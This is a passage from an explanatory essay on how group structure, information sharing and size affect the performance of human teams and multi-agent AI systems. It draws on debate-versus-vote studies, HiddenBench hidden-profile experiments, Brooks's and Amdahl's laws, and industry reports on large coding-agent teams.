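Groups can also work in a way that falls between silence and open discussion, with each member seeing the work of only a few others. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated agents working on a problem with many solutions that were good but not the best. Each agent copied a neighbour that had a better solution, or tried a small change to its own if no neighbour did. Densely connected agents improved faster at first but all got stuck on the same solution, so sparsely connected agents did better in the end.

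That was a computer model, but Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found something similar with people playing a game whose best solutions combined separately developed lines of work. Players in fully connected groups copied whoever was ahead and abandoned the alternatives. Partly connected groups kept several lines going and found complex solutions that the fully connected groups never reached.

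By contrast, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found that the networks that spread information fastest did best. In their 256 web experiments, groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a problem that was supposed to favour sparse networks. Hemmatian and colleagues list this experiment among the evidence that slow networks are better for complex problems, which reverses its main result. They also cite Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) for the claim that networks that gradually grow denser can beat any fixed network. But that experiment tested networks in which participants saw how well others had done and could choose whom to follow, not networks that gradually grew denser.

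Differences in how members copy each other probably explain much of the conflict. Lazer and Friedman's agents always adopted a better solution when they saw one, while Mason and Watts's players could keep exploring after seeing a good result. Hemmatian and colleagues report a study by Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) that fits this explanation. In that study, fast networks did best when members followed the crowd, and slow networks did best when members copied the best performer. Developers can set the copying rule for AI agents in a prompt or program, so they can change the rule and keep the fast network.

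### Debate when everyone has the same facts

In a typical AI debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A vote usually decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five agents on seven tests, from arithmetic to medicine.

With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, a two-round debate 73.8 and a simple vote on the agents' first answers 76.9. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0, 69.3 and 72.4. Longer debates did worse, and after five rounds the average fell to 70.5 percent with Qwen and 67.6 with Llama. Voting scored higher even though debate had the advantage of several times as many written answers.

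Choi and colleagues have a proof that suggests why. Let an agent's belief in the right answer be p = a/s, where s is the number of answers it has counted so far and a is how many of those were right. It now reads m answers from agents who are each right with probability p. On average mp of these are right, so the agent's expected new belief is

(a + mp) / (s + m) = (sp + mp) / (s + m) = p.

A debate may raise or lower the belief, but on average it leaves it unchanged. The answers also become more alike, so the final vote gains less from combining them. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time on a question with two answers, their majority vote is right 68 percent of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60 percent, the vote is also right 60 percent of the time. Lorenz and colleagues observed the same convergence with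 estimates instead of votes.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them, so a good argument persuades no more often than a bad one. If good arguments were more persuasive, p would rise. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so the reasons apparently had little effect on these models. To find out how much a debate could gain, the researchers prevented agents from abandoning correct answers. Accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9 percent, but this method requires already knowing the answers. Two practical versions, which steered agents towards the majority, improved on ordinary debate but still averaged slightly lower accuracy than the simple vote.

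Choi and colleagues also tried a sparse debate, in which agents saw only some of the others. It never differed from the fully connected version by more than about one percentage point on average. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which moderately sparse networks of AI agents did best, because they let useful information through while slowing the spread of mistakes. Both results may be right, because sparse networks protect different lines of work while they develop, and a short multiple-choice question gives agents little room for that.

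### Hidden profiles for language models

None of this tells us what happens when agents know different things. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles, to find out. In one, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and a bridge leading to it, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has a school without privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

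- the river is just below the level of the bridge;
- a dam upstream will release water in a minute;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but the driveway to North Hill is still open. No agent can work this out from its own clue alone.

Across 15 models, groups whose facts were split among members answered correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. People also did three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had every fact. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had every fact. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third for the model, though three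 tasks and one model from 2025 are limited evidence for comparing the two.

The tasks exaggerate the gap somewhat. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents solved when they had all the facts and failed when they didn't. But the gap also appeared in models from other companies.

Further tests narrowed down the cause. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy on the three tasks from 23 to 37 percent, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47. In a sample of 18 tasks, a program then put each agent's facts into its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3 to 98.2. Gemini's starting score is puzzlingly low, since it scored 55 percent on the full set, so the size of its improvement is doubtful. Its final score is still close to perfect, which means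 that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but had failed to share them.

Stasser and Titus expected early disagreement to help people exchange more information. With AI agents, the effect depended on the model. Making one of four agents a dissenter doubled the group's accuracy with GPT-4.1, to 49 percent, but reduced it from 89 to 31 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results were more reliable when, for two rounds before anyone decided, each agent named one or two relevant facts and one reason the favourite might be wrong. All three models that used this method scored between 73 and 80 percent.

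In Han's experiment, a group's success depended closely on how many of the decisive clues its members shared. The puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and no worker saw enough cards to solve it alone. A program checked each worker's record of its cards and added it to a common table. When the table held an average of 36 percent of the decisive clues, the group was right 26 percent of the time. At 76 percent, it was right 96 percent of the time, and with all the clues it was always right. A group of small models with a complete table beat a much larger model without one by 58 percentage points. Han designed the puzzle so that missing clues would be the obstacle, and notes that the group's advantage should disappear where a strong model can gather the facts itself.

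### A test at equal cost

A group can also look clever because it uses more tokens. If four agents exchange messages for three rounds, a fair comparison gives agents working alone the same number of tokens. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison both on questions that every agent can see in full and on hidden profiles.

They express a group's token use as the number of independent agents it would pay for. A group that uses 62,000 tokens, where an agent working alone uses 10,000, has a budget of 6.2. It can then reach three levels:

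1. It is more accurate than one agent.
2. It is more accurate than a majority vote of as many independent agents as its budget would buy.
3. It is more accurate than the pass@n of those agents, the chance that at least one of them is right.

The third level is the hardest to reach because no method of choosing among independent answers can reach it. Voting, comparing stated confidence and asking an expert judge all pick one of the n answers, and that pick can be right only if at least one of the answers is right. So even a perfect judge scores exactly pass@n. A group that scores above pass@n must have produced right answers that its members would not have found separately.

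How far a group that talks can exceed pass@n, the chance that at least one of n agents working alone is right, depends on how accurate those agents are. Each extra agent raises pass@n by at most the accuracy of one agent. If each agent is right 5 percent of the time, six of them have a pass@n of at most 30 percent, and a group that talks could do far better. With agents that are right 90 percent of the time, pass@n is soon close to 100 percent, so talking can add almost nothing.

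Talking did not help when all agents saw the same question. He and colleagues tested debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that hands out subtasks, using a model with 9 billion weights. None of the three beat the vote on any of six tests. On graduate-level science questions, groups of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, were right about 90 percent of the time but did not reach even the first level. One arrangement did beat the vote, but it used the larger model to review the smaller one's answers, so the improvement may have come more from the reviewer's ability than from the exchange.

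HiddenBench gave very different results. Four agents running Qwen3.8-27B each held some of the decisive facts:

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Budget, in independent agents | Points above or below pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 | −33.1 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | −1.5 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts were split | 84.1% | 11.1 | +10.9 |
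| Everyone's facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 | +19.0 |
| Each member's own facts and nothing else | 95.9% | 6.2 | +31.0 |

Forwarding bare facts was the most accurate of these methods and used the fewest resources. In the debates, agents shared conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and other agents adopted these in place of the facts they lacked. Comments could mislead even an agent that had every fact. The second level means little here, because agents with partial facts mostly vote for the wrong option.

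Each of these independent agents had only one member's facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same token budget scored 94.2 percent, almost as much as the group that forwarded facts. Exchanging facts therefore made up for splitting them but added little more. A developer may not need a group if all the facts fit into one agent's context and the agent is allowed to have them. A group can be worth having when the material is too large for one agent. He and colleagues also spread an answer over a set of documents too large for any agent to read in full. Agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0 percent, while a group in which three agents divided the reading and a fourth combined their findings scored 93.0 percent.

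### Hubs that identical agents formed

He and colleagues then limited how many messages agents could read. Each of four identical agents had the right to open one message from another agent. When agents could not transfer this right, the groups solved 49.6 percent of the HiddenBench tasks. Allowing transfers raised accuracy to 67.7 percent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough rights to read every fact and became a hub that worked out the answer for the rest. When a cap on each agent's rights prevented a single hub, agents formed relays, in which one agent told another what it had read.

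Nobody had assigned these roles, but the rules rewarded them, because only an agent that held every private fact could post an analysis, which the system then sent to everyone. Most models still failed to find this arrangement. Of six models, only Qwen3.8-27B formed hubs often. One other did in 4.5 percent of runs, and the remaining four never did.

The self-organised groups also used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, about two thirds of them on coordination, and stayed at the second level. When the researchers chose the hub in advance, the group solved 86.3 percent of the tasks with about half as many tokens and reached the third level.

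The model could also write its own instructions for the group. It described the same kind of hub when given only the rules, and groups that followed its prompt scored 87.9 percent with a budget of 9.2 agents. He and colleagues call this comparison descriptive. These groups did 56 of the 65 tasks, and the independent agents used to grade them came from a different batch of runs. The figures for tokens used for coordination are also descriptive. The result is a good reason to try such prompts, but it is weaker evidence than the figures for forwarding facts.

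### Training successors on the group's own messages

In the same study, He and colleagues also tested whether a group can train a better version of itself. They had the model write 1,500 new hidden profiles and kept 697, using 501 for training and 196 for testing. A program selected opening messages in which an agent stated all its private facts and took no position. The researchers trained a first generation of the model on these messages, and a second on the shortest acceptable messages from the first.

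With the 9-billion-weight model, the original group scored 25.3 percentage points below pass@n, the first generation scored 2.8 below, and the second scored 15.9 above. A control group, whose model went through the same second step but with messages from the original model, scored 3.3 below, so learning from the improved generation helped. The second generation's lead over the control shrank from 19.2 points to 11.5 when the researchers repeated the training with four other random seeds, but it was positive every time. The 27-billion-weight model also improved twice, but the second improvement was only that it used fewer tokens.

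In another run of the smaller model, a single agent given every fact was right 92.7 percent of the time before the first round of training and 92.6 percent after it. On tasks that agents of both generations could solve with all the facts, the group's accuracy with the facts split among its members rose by 17.7 points. The agents had become better at telling each other what they knew, which the program had selected for, but no better at reasoning from it.

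He and colleagues describe this as improvement without a teacher or external labels. It is true that no person marked the answers, but people decided what a good message looks like. In three longer experiments, the feedback came from a simulator that checked plans, the score of the card game Hanabi and, on new hidden profiles, the answers of base-model agents that had seen all the facts. Each of these gave the group information it did not have.

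The longer runs produced four to six generations, with shrinking gains. On planning problems, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 95.0 percent. Part of that gain may come from shorter reasoning, because the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 60 to 27 percent. In Hanabi, the score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25, but the last two gains were small enough to be due to chance. On the hidden profiles, accuracy rose from 50.9 to 88.6 percent, but the final figure is optimistic because the researchers had used the same tasks to choose between versions of the model.

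### Conformity and conventions

Hemmatian and colleagues find that many human patterns reappear among AI agents. They cite Baltaji and colleagues (2024), whose agents dropped correct answers to match the majority, and telling the agents to defend their own view could make this worse. But they also cite Chuang and colleagues (2024), whose agents, unlike people, tended to converge on the accurate answer. Those agents split into camps only when the researchers gave them a confirmation bias.

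The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Talking pulls copies of a model towards the answer the model gives most often, much as a vote does, and this helps only when that answer is right. Models have learned many widely known facts, so agreement will look reliable on a test of such facts.

Groups often have to agree on things that have no right answer, such as which word to use for something. Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name and rewarded them when they chose the same one. The whole population settled on a single name, as in earlier experiments with people, even though each agent could see only its own encounters. A committed minority could overturn an established convention. In the human experiments, this took about a quarter of the population.

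The populations also showed a bias that their members did not. Agents tested alone, with no history, had no preference among the names, but one population after another settled on the same name. A small asymmetry in how agents react to a mismatch would be enough to cause this. Suppose 24 agents start evenly split between names A and B, and whenever two of them disagree, one converts the other, with A winning 55 percent of the time. The chance that the whole population ends up with A is

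1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹²),

or about 92 percent. With 100 agents the power is 50 and the chance is above 99.9 percent. A test of one agent with no history cannot detect the asymmetry, because it appears only when agents disagree.

Hemmatian and colleagues' claim that this effect has no human counterpart is stronger than the evidence supports, because the calculation would apply equally to people who were slightly quicker to adopt one word than another. AI differs in that a developer may run thousands of copies with the same slight asymmetry, whereas people's quirks vary and partly cancel out.

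### Where the information is and what people want

Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion in any group whose members, human or AI, mention only part of what they know. This advantage disappears when members mention everything they know (p = 1), but people seldom do, because they forget things, run out of time and hold back facts that count against their favourite option. The failure comes from the task, but AI groups have a remedy that is much harder to apply to people. A program can copy every agent's facts into a shared record before the discussion starts, though the agents then have more to read.

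HiddenBench shows that AI agents do not solve hidden profiles easily, even though they keep every fact in their context and have no human wish to win the argument, finish early or look capable. Li, Naito and Shirado attribute this to the agents' failure to consider what others might know but have not yet said. That can't be the whole cause, because telling the agents that their information differed helped little. Since the human pattern appeared without most of the human motives, removing a known cause from a group does not guarantee that the pattern will disappear.

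Convergence also has a statistical part, the loss of variety, and a psychological part, the growing confidence that Lorenz and colleagues observed. AI groups can prevent the loss of variety more easily than human groups can. Instances with separate contexts cannot see one another's answers, so a developer can save each one's first answer and count the votes before any discussion begins. Committees use secret ballots for the same purpose, but their members have usually talked beforehand.

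The value of talking depends on how the members' information fits together, which tests of each member alone may not reveal. In an example from Salahshour, two agents answer yes-or-no questions. Both see the same clue, which is right 90 percent of the time, and each also sees a private coin toss. If the tosses match whenever the clue is right and differ whenever it is wrong, the two agents together can answer every question correctly. If the tosses are unrelated, they do no better than one agent. Each agent alone performs equally well in both cases. Exchanging opinions would not help, even with exact statements of confidence, because an agent's toss does not affect its opinion. The agents have to share the tosses themselves, and a developer has to test them together to find out whether sharing is worthwhile.

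## Group size: what happens as members are added

Each new member adds labor and knowledge to a group, but is also one more person to keep informed. Research on this tradeoff goes back to the 1880s, when the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had students pull on a rope attached to a gauge. Students pulling alone averaged 85.3 kilograms of force. In groups of seven they averaged 65.0 kilograms each, and in groups of 14, 61.4.

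The larger groups still pulled harder in total, with about 860 kilograms for 14 students against 455 for seven. Textbooks more often reproduce another of Ringelmann's tables, in which everyone's pull drops by 7 percent of their solo strength with each added member. Eight workers at 49 percent then produce the same total as seven at 56 percent, 3.92 times one person's output. This steady decline can't continue for long. With 14 members, it would leave each at 9 percent of solo strength, whereas the students in groups of 14 still managed 72 percent.

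### Lost effort and lost timing

Ringelmann mainly blamed timing, because people on a rope do not all pull at the same moment. Alan Ingham and colleagues (1974) separated timing from effort by blindfolding participants and placing behind them confederates who only pretended to pull. Participants who thought two others were helping pulled at about 85 percent of their solo strength, and adding more pretend helpers made little further difference.

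Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979) measured how much sound people made when shouting alone and in groups. In real groups of six, each person added only 36 percent as much sound as when shouting alone. People who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent as much. Lower effort therefore reduced each person's sound to 74 percent, and voices that were out of step or cancelled each other reduced it further, to about 49 percent of that amount.

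The psychologist Ivan Steiner (1972) described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus process loss, which he divided into lost motivation and lost coordination. How potential productivity changes with group size depends on the task. When members pull on a rope, their strength adds up. When a puzzle needs only one solver, potential rises with group size, as pass@n (the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds) rises with n. When every member has to succeed, potential falls. If each of 100 members independently has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a mistake, the chance that all of them avoid one is only 37 percent. A group of copies of its ablest member has no weaker members, but each copy can still make random mistakes.

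Lost motivation looks like a problem that depends on the kind of member, since a language model doesn't get tired or resent doing more than its share. But agents can fail to help each other even without these motives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. This is evidence of poor cooperation, but evidence of loafing would have to show the same agent doing less as its group grows.

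### Brooks's law with copies in place of recruits

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which ran late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated his law that adding people to a late software project makes it later, while admitting that he was oversimplifying outrageously. He attributed the added delay to training, communication and tasks that cannot be split.

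In a case much like one he worked through, three programmers have nine person-months of work left, so they will finish in three months. Their manager hires two more people, and one of the three spends a month training them while the other two complete two person-months of work, leaving seven. Five people then need another 1.4 months, so the project finishes after 2.4 months instead of three. Training alone does not delay the project. Hiring would delay it only if dividing the work five ways and keeping five people informed added more than three person-months.

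If the two recruits are copies of a trained model, nobody has to spend a month teaching them to program, and the five workers could finish in 1.8 months. The copies still have to learn about the project. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each new agent started with no context and spent significant time orienting itself, so he had the agents keep detailed notes for their successors. Reading notes takes no time from an experienced colleague. But an employee learns a project once, while each of the nearly 2,000 sessions in Carlini's project started afresh. A developer could avoid some of this repetition by starting agents from a saved context.

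The number of possible links between n members is

n(n − 1) / 2,

so eight members have 28 links and 32 members have 496. Four times as many members have nearly 18 times as many links. This is arithmetic and applies to copies as much as to people, but it counts the conversations that could happen. If everyone reports to one coordinator, eight members need only seven links and 32 need 31. Human organisations use the same remedy, and in both cases the coordinator may end up with too much to read.

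Each link may also take more work than sending a message. Canhui Liu argues that the main overhead in agent groups is making one agent's context usable by the next, which includes summarising it, checking it and correcting misunderstandings. According to Liu, adding an agent is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking outweigh this overhead plus that of computing and oversight.

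### Work that has to be done in order

Brooks's example of a task that cannot be split was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it. Most jobs can be split in part. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out what this means for machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time for a single worker, and a fraction s of it has to be done in sequence. With n workers sharing the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n, so the speed-up is

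1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times and 1,000 agents 9.9 times, and the speedup stays below 10 times however many agents are added.

Amdahl's law by itself never makes a project later, because it leaves out communication. Suppose each agent also spends a time c on every colleague. The job then takes

s + (1 − s)/n + c(n − 1),

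which is shortest when n is about √((1 − s)/c). If c is a thousandth of the whole job, the best size is 30 agents, with a speed-up of 6.3. A team of 100 manages only 4.8. This is Brooks's law without any training costs. If contact became 100 times cheaper, the best size would rise only tenfold, to 300 agents, and the speed-up to 9.4.

The lesson depends on the task, but AI can soften it in a way that people cannot. A model that works ten times as fast as a person also gets through the sequential tenth of the job ten times as fast, even working alone. The law also assumes a job of fixed size. A hundred agents may be able to write 100 reports even if they cannot finish one report 100 times faster.

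### Teams of up to nine agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require many steps, and gave every configuration the same prompts and tools. Their teams came in four designs:

- independent, in which agents work without messages and a program joins their outputs;
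- centralised, in which an orchestrator hands out tasks and checks the results;
- decentralised, in which agents debate with one another;
- hybrid, which has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
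| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third assessed a firm's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team used up its budget by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

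Kim, Gu and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. The table loosely fits this, except for office tasks. The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The claim requires that adding agents helps less when a single agent is already good. The regression includes a term for this, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many terms, or when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The remaining result was that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which does not show that adding agents helps less on those tasks.

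The best support for the 45 percent rule comes from the software and command-line tests, where it correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

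They also report a trade-off between tools and coordination. They argue that teams do worse on tasks with many tools because each agent has too little of the budget left to use them well. The evidence for this is confusing. The relevant coefficient, −0.096, applies to efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. Single agents have the highest efficiency, so a negative coefficient, taken at face value, means that having more tools helps teams relative to single agents. On the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), debating teams slightly outscored single agents.

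The paper's figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused in transcripts, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 percent, a ratio of only 1.2. The program that joined the independent agents' outputs could not compare them or take a vote, so even this result is weak evidence of how independent attempts would perform with a good way of choosing among them.

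The full regression explains 37.3 percent of the variance in configurations that the researchers held back. A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 percent, so all the measurements of coordination add about one percentage point. The full regression is more useful for choosing among the five designs, identifying the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for a choice based on capability alone. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the regression's predictions of success rates transferred poorly to new benchmarks.

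In a smaller test, the researchers varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. The researchers also estimated that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the turns they take. Under a fixed budget this leaves little for each agent, so the researchers put the hard limit at three or four agents.

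That ceiling depends on the fixed budget. When a firm hires a tenth employee, the other nine still have all their working hours, but in this experiment a tenth agent would have left less of the budget for each of the others. The paper is also unclear about whether budgets were equal. It describes reasoning tokens as matched, but hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents while having only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used several times as many tokens. The models also date from 2025, and better ones may coordinate better.

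Even two agents can work poorly together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when researchers paired them to share work. Two agents have only one link, so the growth in links cannot explain the loss.

### Eight agents and the cost per head

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested much larger teams. Teams of one to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the same model and roles each time. As agents were added, tokens per agent fell to a minimum near eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other, then rose. Wu and colleagues describe this minimum as the point where parallel work and coordination balance.

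Tokens per agent, the total divided by the number of agents, cannot show that eight agents are best. The total kept rising with every increase in team size. Suppose a project uses 64 units of tokens regardless of team size, plus 10 for each agent and n² for communication among n agents. One agent then uses 75 units. Eight agents use 208, or 26 each, the lowest figure per agent for any team size. Use per agent falls because the fixed 64 units are divided among more agents. But if both teams produce the same application, the single agent has done it with about a third of the tokens.

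The experiment on team size does not show which size is best, because it did not measure how good the applications were or how quickly the teams built them. Wu and colleagues did measure quality when they tested their own design, in which specialists work through a coordinator. Over five applications, their design completed 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, which they ran as a single agent. Their design used about as many tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. They did not vary the number of agents in that comparison, and a difference of 3.7 points over five applications could easily be due to chance.

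### Large teams at work

The evidence from companies covers bigger teams and harder work than the experiments do, but has few controls. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search, typically starts three to five subagents and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

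Much of this gain probably came from using more tokens. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic acknowledges that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens for the task. However, a single agent cannot always make use of more tokens, because its context fills up and it runs searches one after another. Searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

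The lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish before continuing. If one search in ten is very slow, a batch of five has a 41 percent chance of including a slow one, and a batch of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance. This is the same formula as pass@n, but here a larger group raises the chance of a delay. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents distracted each other with updates. Anthropic dealt with this by telling the lead agent how many subagents to use for each type of question.

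Carlini's team of 16 agents had no leader. Their task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work and merged its changes with the other agents'. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

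While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents began compiling the core of Linux, it behaved as a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 15 of the agents added nothing. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one, so that agents could look for different bugs in different files. This better test reduced the sequential part of the work, the s in Amdahl's formula, without changing the agents.

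That solution required an existing compiler to compare against, which a team building something new would not have. The agents' compiler also produced less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, and towards the end of the project new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini did not test whether one agent could have done the same work in 16 times as long, so the project shows that a team of 16 can work, but not how much the team added.

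Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran many more agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

At first all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which only one of them could change at a time. Twenty agents got as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for the file. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. This resembles loafing, but a model that learned to avoid conflicts with other agents' work would behave the same way without reducing its effort.

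In the final design, planners divided the project into areas and could appoint subplanners for parts of them. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers, and reported to the planner that had requested the task. The developers had earlier used an integrator to check and merge all the work, but removed it when hundreds of workers were queueing for it. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports a peak of about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

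This speed required tolerating some errors. When every change had to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor instead let a small, steady number of errors remain and proposed a final clean-up before release. Hardware also became a limit, because hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the machine's disk.

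Lin says that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but this doesn't show that the browser's features worked. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). The project used trillions of tokens to produce over a million lines, on the order of a million tokens per line, whereas Carlini's team used about 21,000 per line. The programs are too different for a fair comparison, and neither figure counts lines that agents wrote and later replaced. But one would expect a gap of that size if much of a very large team's work goes into redoing and repairing other work.

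The two companies' experience suggests that Brooks's law does not set a fixed limit on how many copies of an AI can work together. Twenty agents were too many under one arrangement, but hundreds could work at once under another. Reducing contact between agents and dividing the work helped, as it does with people. Developers could easily try one arrangement after another with copies, because no one objects when they eliminate the integrator's role.

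### More researchers and more progress

The effect of adding members matters most in science and technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found that research effort in farming and medicine has grown while the rate of progress has held steady or fallen.

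This could happen because the easier discoveries come first, or because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Economists often describe the duplication with a formula in which progress is proportional to

L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers increases progress by 41 percent, and 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. The chip figures cannot tell us what λ is, since the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rose together. They are good evidence that a field needs ever more effort to keep up its pace, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers doubled tomorrow.

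There is some direct evidence that large fields use their members badly. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers and found that in fields with more papers, citations concentrate on works that are already famous. They suggest that scholars with so many papers to read have no time to consider new ideas properly, so they rely on work everyone already knows. If so, this part of the lesson is member-based and should be weaker for AI, which can read far more. But it would still apply if all the AI's copies considered the same papers important.

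Duplication could be worse among AI copies than among human researchers, or almost absent, depending on how they are organised. If 100 researchers each choose at random from 100 promising ideas, they will try about 63 different ones. Copies with the same preferences would try fewer. But a planner could assign each copy a different idea, so that all 100 are tried. Human scientists often have rivals to hide their plans from, while copies with a single owner do not. The planner can assign only ideas that someone has already thought of, though, and the correlation between copies is still a handicap in coming up with new ones.

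Some causes of diminishing returns come from human limits. When a field expands quickly, it may have to recruit less able people, and each generation has to study longer to reach the frontier. The thousandth copy of the best AI researcher is as able as the first and starts with the knowledge in its weights. Returns also diminish because the easy ideas in a subject run out. This would affect AI at least as much, because faster research uses up those ideas sooner.

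Even strong diminishing returns might not make progress slow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines cheaper hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast and λ were 0.5, their contribution would still multiply by 3.2 every year. The human workforce in chip research grew by about 7 percent a year, so with the same λ its contribution would have grown by about 3 percent a year. Genewein and colleagues expect AI progress to be slow if each equal step in capability takes exponentially more compute, and exponential if capability rises in proportion to compute, but they do not predict which will hold.

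The tenfold figure is an upper limit for the number of researchers, since developers may use much of the extra compute for larger models or experiments. When AI researchers test their ideas by training other models, those experiments take up machines that could otherwise run the researchers themselves. Many experiments also take a minimum amount of time. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, Amdahl's law allows at most a fivefold speed-up, however many AI researchers do the rest, unless one of them finds a quicker experiment.

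## Modularity and the division of labour

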